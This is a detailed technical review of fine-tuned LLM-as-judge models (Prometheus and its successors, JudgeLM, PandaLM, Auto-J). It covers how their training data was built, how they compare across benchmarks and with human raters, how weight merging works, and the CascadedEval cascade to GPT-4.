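Answers written to earn a particular score often don't deserve that score. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers in Feedback Bench, a test set built in the same way as the training data, without showing it the target scores. Its grades correlated with the target scores at only 0.74. Random variation in GPT-4's grading explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it, because when GPT-4 graded answers from three other benchmarks twice, the two rounds correlated at between 0.84 and 0.95.

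An advantage of this method is that the feedback can be specific, because a teacher that has just left out the warning about the baby can point out the omission without being skilled at finding errors. The student also trains on many examples of bad, middling and good work, a spread that is hard to get from existing answers. When Kim and colleagues worked with FLASK, a collection of graded answers from other models, they found its scores heavily skewed towards 5 and had to cut 67,500 answers to 30,000 to balance the scores.

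This method can't teach the student to find mistakes that its teacher made without noticing. Suppose the reference-quality answer about the kitchen had recommended a heat gun at full power, which can release toxic lead fumes. Because GPT-4 wrote that answer to earn a 5, the label would be 5 and the feedback would praise it. Conversely, if GPT-4 aims for a 2 but writes a good answer, its feedback still has to justify a 2, and the student practices inventing faults.

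Deliberate flaws may also differ from natural ones. A strong model asked to write a weak answer can leave something out or stay vague, while a weak model's ordinary answer may be complete and sound confident but have one wrong step in the middle. A judge can become very good at spotting the first kind of flaw without getting much better at spotting the second.

### High scores at home, lower scores elsewhere

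Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus on Feedback Bench and on three sets of answers from other models. Vicuna Bench and MT-bench have 80 chat questions each, for which the team wrote rubrics. FLASK has 200 tasks and 12 general criteria, such as factuality and logical correctness. The table gives Pearson correlations with the target scores on Feedback Bench and with GPT-4's own grades on the other three sets, so GPT-4's row shows its agreement with itself on those three.

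| Judge | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.558 | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.336 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B trained on FLASK | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4 | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

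Prometheus beat its teacher, GPT-4, on Feedback Bench, but that doesn't make it the better judge. It had trained on 100,000 answers that GPT-4 wrote to match assigned scores, and it had evidently learned what GPT-4 writes when asked for a "2" or a "4", including any habits unrelated to quality. Kim and colleagues themselves called the result natural for a model trained on such data.

On the other three benchmarks its correlation was about 0.47. Shared variance, the square of the correlation, fell from 74% on Feedback Bench to 22%. Prometheus did equally well on Feedback Bench with rubrics from its training data (0.861) and with new ones (0.860), so new rubrics did not cause the drop. It had learned to apply unfamiliar criteria as long as the answers were of a familiar kind. Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ too, because those in the Feedback Collection are long and detailed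 while the outside benchmarks mostly ask short questions.

Even so, training clearly helped. On all three outside benchmarks, Prometheus beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Llama 2 models without this training, including the 70-billion-parameter one. The model trained on FLASK's 12 criteria did better than Prometheus on FLASK and worse on the other two, which again shows how much it helps a judge when a test resembles its training data. Huang and colleagues later ran Prometheus on the test sets of other fine-tuned judges and found similar weaknesses.

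### Comparisons with people

The best-known result comes from a much smaller test, in which nine crowd workers scored 45 answers from 1 to 5, each against its own rubric. Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with theirs, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With only 45 answers, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the test doesn't show a clear difference between it and GPT-4. Some of the answers came from Feedback Bench, where GPT-4's answers were designed to be spread evenly across quality levels, and a wide spread makes a high correlation easier to reach.

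Prometheus did less well in a larger comparison. In *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), the group compared several judges with human scores for 2,000 FLASK answers. Prometheus 13B reached 0.449, slightly below Auto-J at 0.473 and far below a newer version of GPT-4 at 0.679.

The crowd workers also compared pieces of feedback, preferring Prometheus's to GPT-4's in 58.67% of comparisons and to GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 79.57%. Each pairing had only three raters, who saw 45 items each, so there were at most 135 judgments for the GPT-4 comparison. If those judgments were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 67%. But the three raters judged the same items, so the judgments were not independent, and the lead over GPT-4 could easily be chance.

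When raters rejected feedback, it was mostly because GPT-4's was too general or Prometheus's was too critical. Kim and colleagues think a model that only evaluates tends to look for improvements. The balanced scores in the training data may also contribute, because four out of five answers deserved less than a 5 and came with an explanation of what was wrong.

Specific feedback can please raters even when it is wrong. In one example, a man stands facing a pole shortly after sunrise, and the pole's shadow falls exactly to his right. The shadow points west, so he is facing south. ChatGPT had answered east. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct direction, while Prometheus's longer and more forceful feedback stated that he was facing west. Of the two, the raters marked GPT-4's feedback as too abstract.

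The human test left out maths and code, where checking an answer takes the most work. A code example in the paper suggests that this omission mattered. The task was to count how often a particular word appears in a file, but the program overwrites that word with each new word it reads, so it counts them all. GPT-4, the teacher model, explained the bug and gave the program a 3. Prometheus called the program correct, praised its error handling and gave it a 5. Kim and colleagues also trained a version based on Code Llama, a model specialised in programming, and present its score of 3 as an improvement. That score is more sensible, but this version's feedback also states that the program counts the word correctly.

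### How much the reference answer does

Prometheus normally receives a reference answer when it grades, so it can compare the two answers without first having to work out what a good one would contain. Reference answers also reduced GPT-4's grading errors on maths questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

The Feedback Collection rewards this strategy especially well. GPT-4 had the reference answer in its prompt when it wrote the weaker answers, so whatever it left out or spoiled shows up in a comparison of the two. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by retraining the 7-billion-parameter model without one component at a time:

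| Version of Prometheus 7B | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer hurt performance most on both tests, but on Vicuna Bench removing the rubric hurt almost as much. The rubric matters less on Feedback Bench, probably because GPT-4 wrote each task to fit its rubric, so a judge can often guess the criterion from the task.

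Learning to write feedback made a large difference on Feedback Bench but a difference of only 0.04 on Vicuna Bench, which could be chance with only 320 answers. Auto-J's verdicts didn't benefit from its training on explanations either. In both experiments, then, written critiques added little to the accuracy of scores outside the training distribution, though they may still be useful to people who read them.

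The 2024 follow-up gives a better idea of how much judging the student can do alone, because its standard is human scores. It compares the two Prometheus 2 judges with the models they were trained from, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B, both from the French company Mistral AI:

| Judge | FLASK with reference | FLASK without | BiGGen Bench with reference | BiGGen Bench without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
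| Mistral 7B, untrained | 0.374 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.403 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained | 0.386 | 0.377 | 0.322 | 0.320 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.599 | 0.554 |

On FLASK, the larger student was 0.169 ahead of its untrained base model with a reference answer but only 0.034 ahead without one. It had mostly learned to compare an answer with a reference. On BiGGen Bench, where every item has its own rubric, about two thirds of the lead remained without a reference. Removing the reference on FLASK hurt GPT-4 much less than the students, presumably because GPT-4 could solve more of the tasks itself.

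GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for Vicuna Bench and MT-bench, so Prometheus still depended on its teacher at test time. This also makes the agreement between the two models harder to interpret. If a reference was wrong, both models would mark down correct answers that contradicted it, and the correlation between their scores would rise.

### Prometheus 2 and the Preference Collection

The first Prometheus could only score one answer at a time. It gave whole numbers from 1 to 5, so two answers often tied. To compare answers, the team sampled scores repeatedly until one came out ahead. On HHH Alignment, a set of 221 answer pairs that tests for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it matched people's choice 79.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the model before Prometheus training and 88.7% for GPT-4.

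Kim and colleagues built the Preference Collection from the Feedback Collection so that the successor could also compare answers directly. The five answers to each of the 20,000 tasks form ten pairs, for a total of 200,000, and the answer with the higher target score in each pair counts as the better one. GPT-4's prompt identified the better answer, and GPT-4 wrote a new explanation comparing the two. The better answer came first in exactly half the pairs, which removes one source of position bias.

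These labels are also specifications, and they inherit the errors of the original scores. In four of the ten pairs, the answers are only one point apart, so one answer that misses its target score can reverse the true order. On Preference Bench, the matching test set, GPT-4 chose the specified winner in 85.5% of pairs, Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, in 89.9%, and Prometheus 2 7B in 93.3%. As on Feedback Bench, the student predicts the labels better than its teacher does.

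Five annotators checked 200 of the new explanations and found 99.5% consistent with the verdict and 98.5% consistent with the criterion. In 88% of cases, they preferred the new explanation to the two old pieces of feedback placed side by side. These checks did not cover whether the verdict was correct.

### Merging two judges

The obvious way to get a judge that can do both jobs is joint training, which means fine-tuning one model on both data sets. Kim and colleagues trained two separate judges from the same base model instead and then combined their weights. If $\theta_d$ stands for the weights of the pointwise judge and $\theta_p$ for those of the pairwise judge, the simplest version is a weighted average:

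$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that is 0.34 in the pointwise judge and 0.28 in the pairwise judge becomes 0.31. Merging needs no further training, and the merged model is no larger or slower than either judge. Merging is possible because both judges started from the same model, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The final models used a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly drops some of each judge's changes from the base model and scales up the rest before combining them.

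In the comparison below, pointwise results are average correlations with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, MT-bench and FLASK. Pairwise results are average agreement with people on HHH Alignment, MT-bench and Auto-J's test pairs.

| Training | 7B pointwise | 7B pairwise | 8x7B pointwise | 8x7B pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Pointwise data only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
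| Pairwise data only | – | 72.6% | – | 75.4% |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Joint training made pointwise grading worse than training on pointwise data alone at both model sizes, while merging made it better. The evidence for pairwise comparison is mixed. Merging gained almost four points on the larger model but only 0.4 on the smaller one. On the smaller model, merging did worse than joint training on HHH Alignment (74.7% against 80.1%) but better on the other two sets.

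The comparison calls for some caution. The smaller merged judge's average of 0.624 includes a FLASK score of 0.659, but the main results list that score as 0.617, which would lower the average to 0.610. The team also chose DARE-Linear after trying six merging methods on the same benchmarks it reports. Neither issue changes the conclusion much, because the plain weighted average did nearly as well as DARE-Linear in those trials.

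Kim and colleagues tested whether merging helped only because averaging models can cancel random errors, whatever the models learned. They merged two pointwise judges trained with different random seeds, and did the same with two pairwise judges. Both merged models did slightly worse than a single judge, so the benefit must come from combining the two kinds of training. Varying $\alpha$ suggested that pairwise training helps pointwise grading more than the reverse. They have no theory of why merging works, but their best guess is that the two tasks are similar enough for the weights to be compatible, and different enough to interfere when one model learns both at once.

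### How close Prometheus 2 came to its teacher

| Test and standard | Prometheus 13B | Mixtral 8x7B, untrained | Prometheus 2 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Bench, GPT-4's scores | 0.492 | 0.566 | 0.685 |
| MT-bench, GPT-4's scores | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.665 |
| FLASK, GPT-4's scores | 0.462 | 0.483 | 0.659 |
| FLASK, human scores | 0.449 | 0.420 | 0.555 |

Prometheus 2 did much better than its predecessor on all four, but a good part of the improvement came from the base model. Mixtral, with no training as a judge, agreed with GPT-4 more closely than the original Prometheus did. In agreement with human scores, Prometheus 2 (0.555) was close to Claude 3 Opus (0.573) but well behind GPT-4 (0.679).

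Pairwise results against human labels varied more. On Auto-J's test pairs without ties, Prometheus 2 8x7B reached 80.0%, compared with 73.5% for untrained Mixtral and 83.1% for GPT-4. On MT-bench pairs it reached 72.0%, hardly more than Mixtral's 71.4%, while GPT-4 reached 79.9%. Prometheus 2 also did better when it compared two answers directly. When it scored them separately, its accuracy on Auto-J's pairs fell to 66.5%.

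Training seems to have taught the student GPT-4's scoring preferences in particular. Before training, the correlations of Mixtral's scores with those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differed by no more than 0.013 on any of the three benchmarks. Afterwards, the correlation with GPT-4 was higher by 0.033 to 0.051. Mistral 7B shifted in the same direction on all three. If training had only improved the student's ability to judge quality, there would be no obvious reason for its scores to move closer to one strong judge's than to the other's. This shift concerns scores for other models' answers. Later experiments tested directly whether models trained on the Preference Collection overrate their teacher's answers.

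### M-Prometheus: a new teacher and more languages

*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to other languages. The team kept the English data from GPT-4 and added examples in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its text in those languages was more fluent. The teacher again received the target score first. The rubrics and feedback stayed in English.

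Pombal and colleagues made two useful changes to the recipe. They included no reference answer in half the new tasks, so the student also practised judging without one. They also formed only five pairs from each set of five answers, pairing the best answer with each of the others and the 4-point answer with the 2-point one. Only one of those pairs is a single point apart, which should mean fewer wrong labels, though they don't give this as their reason. Separately, they added 80,000 translations written to earn scores from 1 to 5.

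The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The first three tests below measure how often a judge picks the better of two answers. MM-Eval consists mostly of text by native speakers, while M-RewardBench is a translation of the English RewardBench. The literary test compares a judge's ranking of translated book passages with a human ranking. For the last test, a small model wrote 30 answers to each request in French, Chinese and Hindi, and the judge picked one. The figure is how often that pick is expected to beat the model's ordinary answer.

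| Judge | MM-Eval | M-RewardBench | RewardBench | Literary translation | Win rate of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 66.1% | 78.0% | 78.2% | 0.18 | 55.9% |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 69.7% | 77.5% | 76.8% | 0.44 | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 68.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 54.6% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 77.3% | 79.5% | 79.7% | 0.48 | 64.4% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 64.3% | 75.2% | 74.1% | 0.32 | 62.8% |
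| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 0.39 | – |

At 7 and 14 billion parameters, training slightly lowered accuracy on both versions of RewardBench, where a good general-purpose model could already do as well as a distilled judge. On MM-Eval it raised accuracy by 3.6 and 9.1 points, and M-Prometheus did particularly well there on safety, linguistics and spotting answers that mix languages. Training also brought large gains in literary translation, for which the training data was made specifically, and in picking among many answers. The last result is more convincing than Auto-J's similar experiment because Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote none of the training data, graded the picks, whereas in Auto-J's experiment the teacher did. Pombal and colleagues did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the teacher for the new data, as a judge, so it is unknown how close the students came to it.

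They also trained four base models on the English data of Prometheus 2. Replacing Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5 7B raised accuracy on M-RewardBench from 64.5% to 78.2%, a larger gain than any change to the training data produced on that test. Data written from scratch in each language worked better than translations of the English data on every test except M-RewardBench, which is itself translated.

### Later uses

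The group's code page, prometheus-eval, also lists Prometheus-Vision, a 2024 judge for models that handle images as well as text. The rubric format spread more widely than any of the judges. *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) used the Prometheus prompt with five judges to grade 103 models on 765 items, each with its own rubric and reference answer. People wrote the first 385 items, GPT-4 wrote more in the same style, and the researchers checked them all. Under one rubric, for example, the judge checks whether a solution to a maths problem substitutes variables several times to simplify the number 560, a far more precise criterion than whether the solution is helpful.

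Researchers in 2026 still use these judges for comparison. *BoRP* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way to score conversations, uses M-Prometheus 14B as its specialised judge, partly because it handles Chinese. M-Prometheus graded 6,200 conversations an hour on a single data-centre graphics processor, and writing out the feedback took much of that time. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for AI agents that use software tools, includes Prometheus 2. The other judges score four criteria in one call, but Prometheus 2 needs four calls because it learned to grade by one rubric at a time.

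## Four fine-tuned judges tested on each other's data

Prometheus scored much higher on its own benchmark than on answers from other models. To find out whether other student judges have the same weakness, Huang and colleagues ran JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets and on several outside tests. They concluded that a fine-tuned judge can do as well as GPT-4 on the kind of test it was built for, but can't replace GPT-4 in general.

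### JudgeLM and PandaLM

JudgeLM learned from GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues spent about $4,000 on its 100,000 training examples and used them to train Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama, at three sizes. Model size mattered more than the amount of data. A 33-billion-parameter model trained on 3,500 examples agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of test pairs, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on all 100,000 agreed on 83.7%.

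Zhu and colleagues also found that their students depended on the format of the training prompts. A small student trained without reference answers agreed with GPT-4 on 75.9% of pairs. Adding reference answers at test time lowered agreement to 73.1%, though it should have helped. When trained on both formats, the student reached 76.9% without references and 80.4% with them.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), a different team from Shepherd's, built *PandaLM* as a cheap way to choose training settings such as the learning rate. They collected answers from five models of about 7 billion parameters and had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, pick the better of two or declare a tie, explain its choice and write a reference answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes reversed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, so they discarded those cases and trained a Llama model on the remaining 300,000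 examples. On 170 instructions, people rated models tuned with PandaLM's chosen settings better than models tuned with standard settings in 79.8 cases on average, and worse in 25.2.

All four judges were distilled from OpenAI models. In their overview, Huang and colleagues list humans as the annotators of Auto-J's training data, but the human labels only filtered judgments that GPT-4 had written.

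### Scores on other judges' tests

People labeled the PandaLM and Auto-J test sets. GPT-4 labeled JudgeLM's, with corrections by Zhu and colleagues. Prometheus's labels are the target scores that GPT-4 was given before it wrote the answers. The table shows accuracy on the JudgeLM and PandaLM sets, agreement with people on Auto-J's, and correlation with the target scores on Prometheus's set with new rubrics.

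| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B, comparing two answers | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | – |
| Prometheus 13B, grading each answer | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% | 64.4% | 42.7% | 0.563 |
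| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.2% | 76.0% | 57.0% | 0.741 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.743 |

On its own test, JudgeLM came within two points of GPT-4, but it trailed GPT-4 by 7.6 points on PandaLM's test and 11.6 on Auto-J's. PandaLM beat its teacher, GPT-3.5, on PandaLM's test but lost to it on the other two pairwise tests.

The biggest drops came when a judge had to change its grading method. Prometheus had only ever scored single answers, and it got 24.6% on JudgeLM's test when asked to compare two. Random guessing among "first", "second" and "tie" would get 33%, so Prometheus probably often failed to follow the format. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% when Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and compared the scores. With this method, Prometheus even beat JudgeLM and GPT-3.5 on Auto-J's test. This may be partly because Auto-J's original test gave credit only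 for verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and separate grades can't change with the order.

Results were better among the judges trained on pairs. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and JudgeLM nearly matched PandaLM there. Auto-J also performed best overall of the four, although it had by far the fewest training examples. It was trained on both pairwise comparison and pointwise grading, with data from many sources, which may have helped. But it was also larger than JudgeLM and PandaLM and started from the newer Llama 2, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its data.

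The row for DeepSeek-V3, an open general-purpose model not specially trained to judge, matters most for someone choosing a judge. It beat every student on the two tests with human labels, and on each of the other two, only the student built for that test scored higher. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than the students and costs more to run, but its weights are also public, so privacy and stability are no longer reasons to choose a distilled judge over it.

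Huang and colleagues also tested the students on multi-turn MT-bench conversations, which none of the students had trained on. The students scored between 48.7% and 55.2%, and GPT-4 scored 66.9%.

Huang and colleagues tested only the smallest JudgeLM. On PandaLM's test, Zhu and colleagues measured 65.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 75.2% for the 33-billion-parameter version, so the larger one would probably have closed much of the gap. But scores from different studies are hard to combine. For example, PandaLM 7B's developers reported 59.3% for their model on the same test where Huang and colleagues measured 69.0%.

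### Polished but wrong answers

A judge that looks only at style can do well on ordinary pairs of answers, because better answers are often better written too. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a test that separates instruction following from style. It has 419 pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. Expert annotators agreed on the right choice 94% of the time.

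The adversarial part contains 319 pairs in which the wrong answer tends to look better. In the largest group, Neighbor, a weak model answers the instruction and a stronger writer answers a similar one. For example, if the instruction is "Suggest a title for a poem about autumn," the weak model gives a plain but usable title. The stronger writer, given "Write a poem about autumn," produces a poem, which is more impressive but isn't a title. In GPTInst, GPT-4 writes the similar instruction. For GPTOut, GPT-4 directly writes an attractive but unhelpful or incorrect answer, and for Manual, the researchers made the pairs by hand. The remaining 100 pairs, called Natural, come from existing collections, after the team removed or edited those with no objectively better answer.

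| Group of pairs | JudgeLM 7B | PandaLM 7B | Auto-J 13B | Prometheus 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 62.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 53.0% | 93.5% |
| Neighbor | 23.1% | 16.5% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 64.2% |
| GPTInst | 26.1% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 76.6% |
| GPTOut | 46.8% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 76.6% |
| Manual | 28.3% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 75.0% |

A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50% on LLMBar, so a much lower score usually means that the judge is biased toward the wrong answer. On LLMBar's Neighbor subset, JudgeLM picked the right answer less than a quarter of the time. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of a severe bias toward superficial quality.

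Two features of the test make the students look worse than they are. LLMBar has no ties, but all four students can rate two answers as equal, and such a verdict can't count as correct. Prometheus may have done this often because it has only five whole-number scores to choose from. Zeng and colleagues also selected the adversarial pairs for difficulty. They had ChatGPT judge each candidate pair eight times, using four prompts and both answer orders, and dropped the pair if most of the verdicts were right. ChatGPT and any judge that makes similar mistakes were therefore almost certain to score below 50% on the remaining pairs.

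The low scores also don't show that training as a judge caused the bias. Zeng and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat 70B and Falcon 180B, both general-purpose open models, scored below chance on the adversarial pairs too. Auto-J and Prometheus were trained from smaller Llama 2 Chat models and may have had the weakness before their judge training. Settling this would require testing each starting model before and after that training, which Huang and colleagues did not do.

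GPT-4 is much less swayed by polished answers, so JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus evidently didn't learn that skill from their teacher. PandaLM may have inherited the weakness, since its teacher shares it. The Natural pairs are fairer evidence because Zeng and colleagues did not select them for ChatGPT's mistakes. The four fine-tuned judges scored 53–70% on these pairs, compared with 93.5% for GPT-4. With 100 pairs, PandaLM's 59% is not clearly better than guessing.

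### Single criteria and changed prompts

People often want a judge to check one thing, such as whether an answer is factual or safe. Huang and colleagues tested this with HaluEval for invented facts in summaries, dialogues and answers to questions, ToxicChat for toxic language, and SALAD-Bench for safety. They gave Auto-J and Prometheus their usual prompts and also prompts that named the criterion. The table shows accuracy.

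| Judge and prompt | HaluEval questions | HaluEval summaries | HaluEval dialogues | ToxicChat | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J 13B, usual | 59.6% | 53.5% | 64.5% | 87.7% | 71.8% |
| Auto-J 13B, criterion named | 58.3% | 53.1% | 63.1% | 87.4% | 86.9% |
| Prometheus 7B, usual | 48.9% | 46.6% | 53.4% | 81.2% | – |
| Prometheus 7B, criterion named | 47.9% | 44.5% | 51.0% | 77.1% | – |
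| GPT-3.5 | 57.5% | 62.6% | 72.1% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 72.5% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

Prometheus did worst, though its developers had designed it to grade by specific criteria. Checking facts requires knowledge that a rubric can't supply, and a student model with 7 billion parameters has less of it than GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues conclude that both students have lost the general ability to understand instructions, because naming the criterion made little difference. The results on HaluEval and ToxicChat fit that conclusion, but on SALAD-Bench the safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy by 15 points. Auto-J compared pairs on SALAD-Bench and graded single answers on the other tests, so it may have kept more flexibility in comparing pairs than in grading single answers.

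The best evidence that the fine-tuned judges lost flexibility is that JudgeLM and PandaLM still answered in their old format when Huang and colleagues changed the prompts to ask for reasoning before the verdict. Their accuracy barely changed. GPT-3.5 did give its reasoning first, and its accuracy on PandaLM's test rose from 64.4% to 70.0%.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt gave mixed results. JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test fell from 68.2% to 41.1%, while PandaLM's stayed at 69.0%. Huang and colleagues say that both kinds of prompt greatly improved the proprietary models, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 64.9% with examples, so this kind of drop is not unique to fine-tuned judges. General models can still benefit from better prompts. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8% by giving it a short list of rules.

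Training the student to reason first didn't help either. Huang and colleagues retrained JudgeLM on scores without explanations, on GPT-4's original explanations followed by scores, and on new explanations by o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model built for reasoning. The version trained without explanations did best, with 82.7% on JudgeLM's own test and 85.6% on SALAD-Bench. The version trained on GPT-4's explanations reached 82.3% and 75.2%, and the one trained on o1-preview's did worst, with 78.0% and 72.4%. One possible reason is that o1-preview had to justify scores that GPT-4 had already given, including wrong ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a student could learn from o1-preview's own judgments.

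### The argument that these judges are classifiers

Huang and colleagues argue that training a language model on one task with one prompt turns it into something like a classifier, which can only sort inputs into a fixed set of categories. To test this, they trained three kinds of model on each of the four data sets. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna that writes its verdict as text, as the original students do. The second was the same Vicuna with its text-writing output layer replaced by one that can only produce a category or a number. The third was DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of Vicuna's size that reads text but doesn't write it.

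| Model, trained separately for each test | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.815 |
| Vicuna, classifier | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa, classifier | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.813 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.743 |

DeBERTa nearly matched Vicuna on three of the four tests. It did much worse on Auto-J's test, and Huang and colleagues suspect this is because many items were longer than the 512 tokens it could read. A small classifier can therefore earn most of the points on these in-domain tests, so a student's high score on them is no evidence that it can judge in general.

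The three models also made similar predictions. Their scores on Prometheus's test correlated with one another at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had fitted the same training data instead of learning to evaluate as GPT-4 does.

Because the labels on this test are specified scores, even a student that reproduced every one perfectly would correlate with GPT-4 at only 0.74. Measured against that ceiling, 0.63 falls short by 0.11, much less than the gap between 0.95 and 0.63 suggests.

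JudgeLM's test has a similar problem, because its labels come from an earlier GPT-4 than the one Huang and colleagues used. JudgeLM appeared in October 2023, and their GPT-4 came out that November. They measured agreement on this test with F1, which gives rare verdicts more weight than accuracy does. The three students scored 83–85 against one another and 64–65 against the newer GPT-4. But the newer GPT-4 scored only 73 against the test's labels, so a judge that reproduced those labels perfectly would again have differed considerably from it.

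Still, the correlations do contain evidence for shared errors. Suppose two students correlate with the labels at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the labels are all that their scores have in common. The correlation between the students should then be

$$r_{12} = r_1 r_2$$

For the two Vicuna models, the formula gives 0.815 × 0.831, or about 0.68, but the measured figure was 0.96, so they must depart from the labels in largely the same way. For the text-writing Vicuna and GPT-4, it gives 0.815 × 0.743, or about 0.61, close to the measured 0.63, so GPT-4 seems to share almost none of the Vicuna models' departures from the labels. If those departures reflected real differences in quality that the labels had missed, GPT-4 should share some of them, so it is more likely that the Vicuna models learned the same patterns from the same data.

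This suggests that the training data largely determines how these students judge, whatever model they start from. That is a narrower claim than Huang and colleagues make, and it doesn't imply that every fine-tuned judge must become a narrow classifier. The students became narrow after training on one format, and Zhu and colleagues fixed one such failure by training on a mix of two formats. Prometheus 2 likewise handles both pointwise and pairwise judging. Huang and colleagues accept that more data could reduce some of the problems, but argue that new domains and tasks will always fall outside the training data.

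### CascadedEval

In the 2024 version of their study, the researchers also proposed a remedy, CascadedEval, which they left out of the published version. The student judges every item, and GPT-4 judges again the half about which the student is least confident. They measured confidence by softmax entropy, which shows how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_{t,v}\,\ln p_{t,v}$$

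Here $T$ is the length of the judgment in tokens, and $p_{t,v}$ is the model's probability for vocabulary token $v$ at position $t$. The entropy at a position is about 0.20 if a student gives one verdict a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, and about 0.69 if it gives each 0.5.

High values therefore mean uncertainty, yet the researchers call the measure a confidence score and report better accuracy on the higher-scoring half of the items. That only makes sense if they dropped the minus sign in practice or ranked the items in reverse. With the formula as printed, the items to send to GPT-4 are those with the highest entropy.

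They also tried a calibrated version that subtracts the entropy of the untrained starting model from that of the judge:

$$H_{\text{calibrated}} = H_{\text{judge}} - H_{\text{start}}$$

Calibration is meant to isolate the certainty that came from judge training. A strongly negative value means that training made the model much more certain, which suggests that the item resembles the training data. Calibration made little difference to the results. On the half of the items where JudgeLM was most confident, its average accuracy over four tests was 79.6% using plain entropy to measure confidence and 79.1% using the calibrated version, compared with 68.4% on a random half. For Auto-J, the figures were 73.6%, 74.0% and 66.8%.

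CascadedEval brought JudgeLM's scores close to GPT-4's. But sending any half of the items to GPT-4 would help, so the table includes the expected score when a random half is sent, which is the midpoint between the two models' scores.

| Test | JudgeLM 7B alone | Random half to GPT-4 (expected) | CascadedEval | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.8% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| JudgeLM test | 82.4% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
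| PandaLM test | 68.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J test | 45.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% | 56.9% |
| Average | 69.7% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 78.9% |

Using GPT-4 on half the items accounts for 4.6 points of the 7.8-point average gain, and choosing the right half accounts for the other 3.2. With Auto-J as the student, the average rose from 69.1% to 77.2%, and choosing the right half again contributed 3.2 points.

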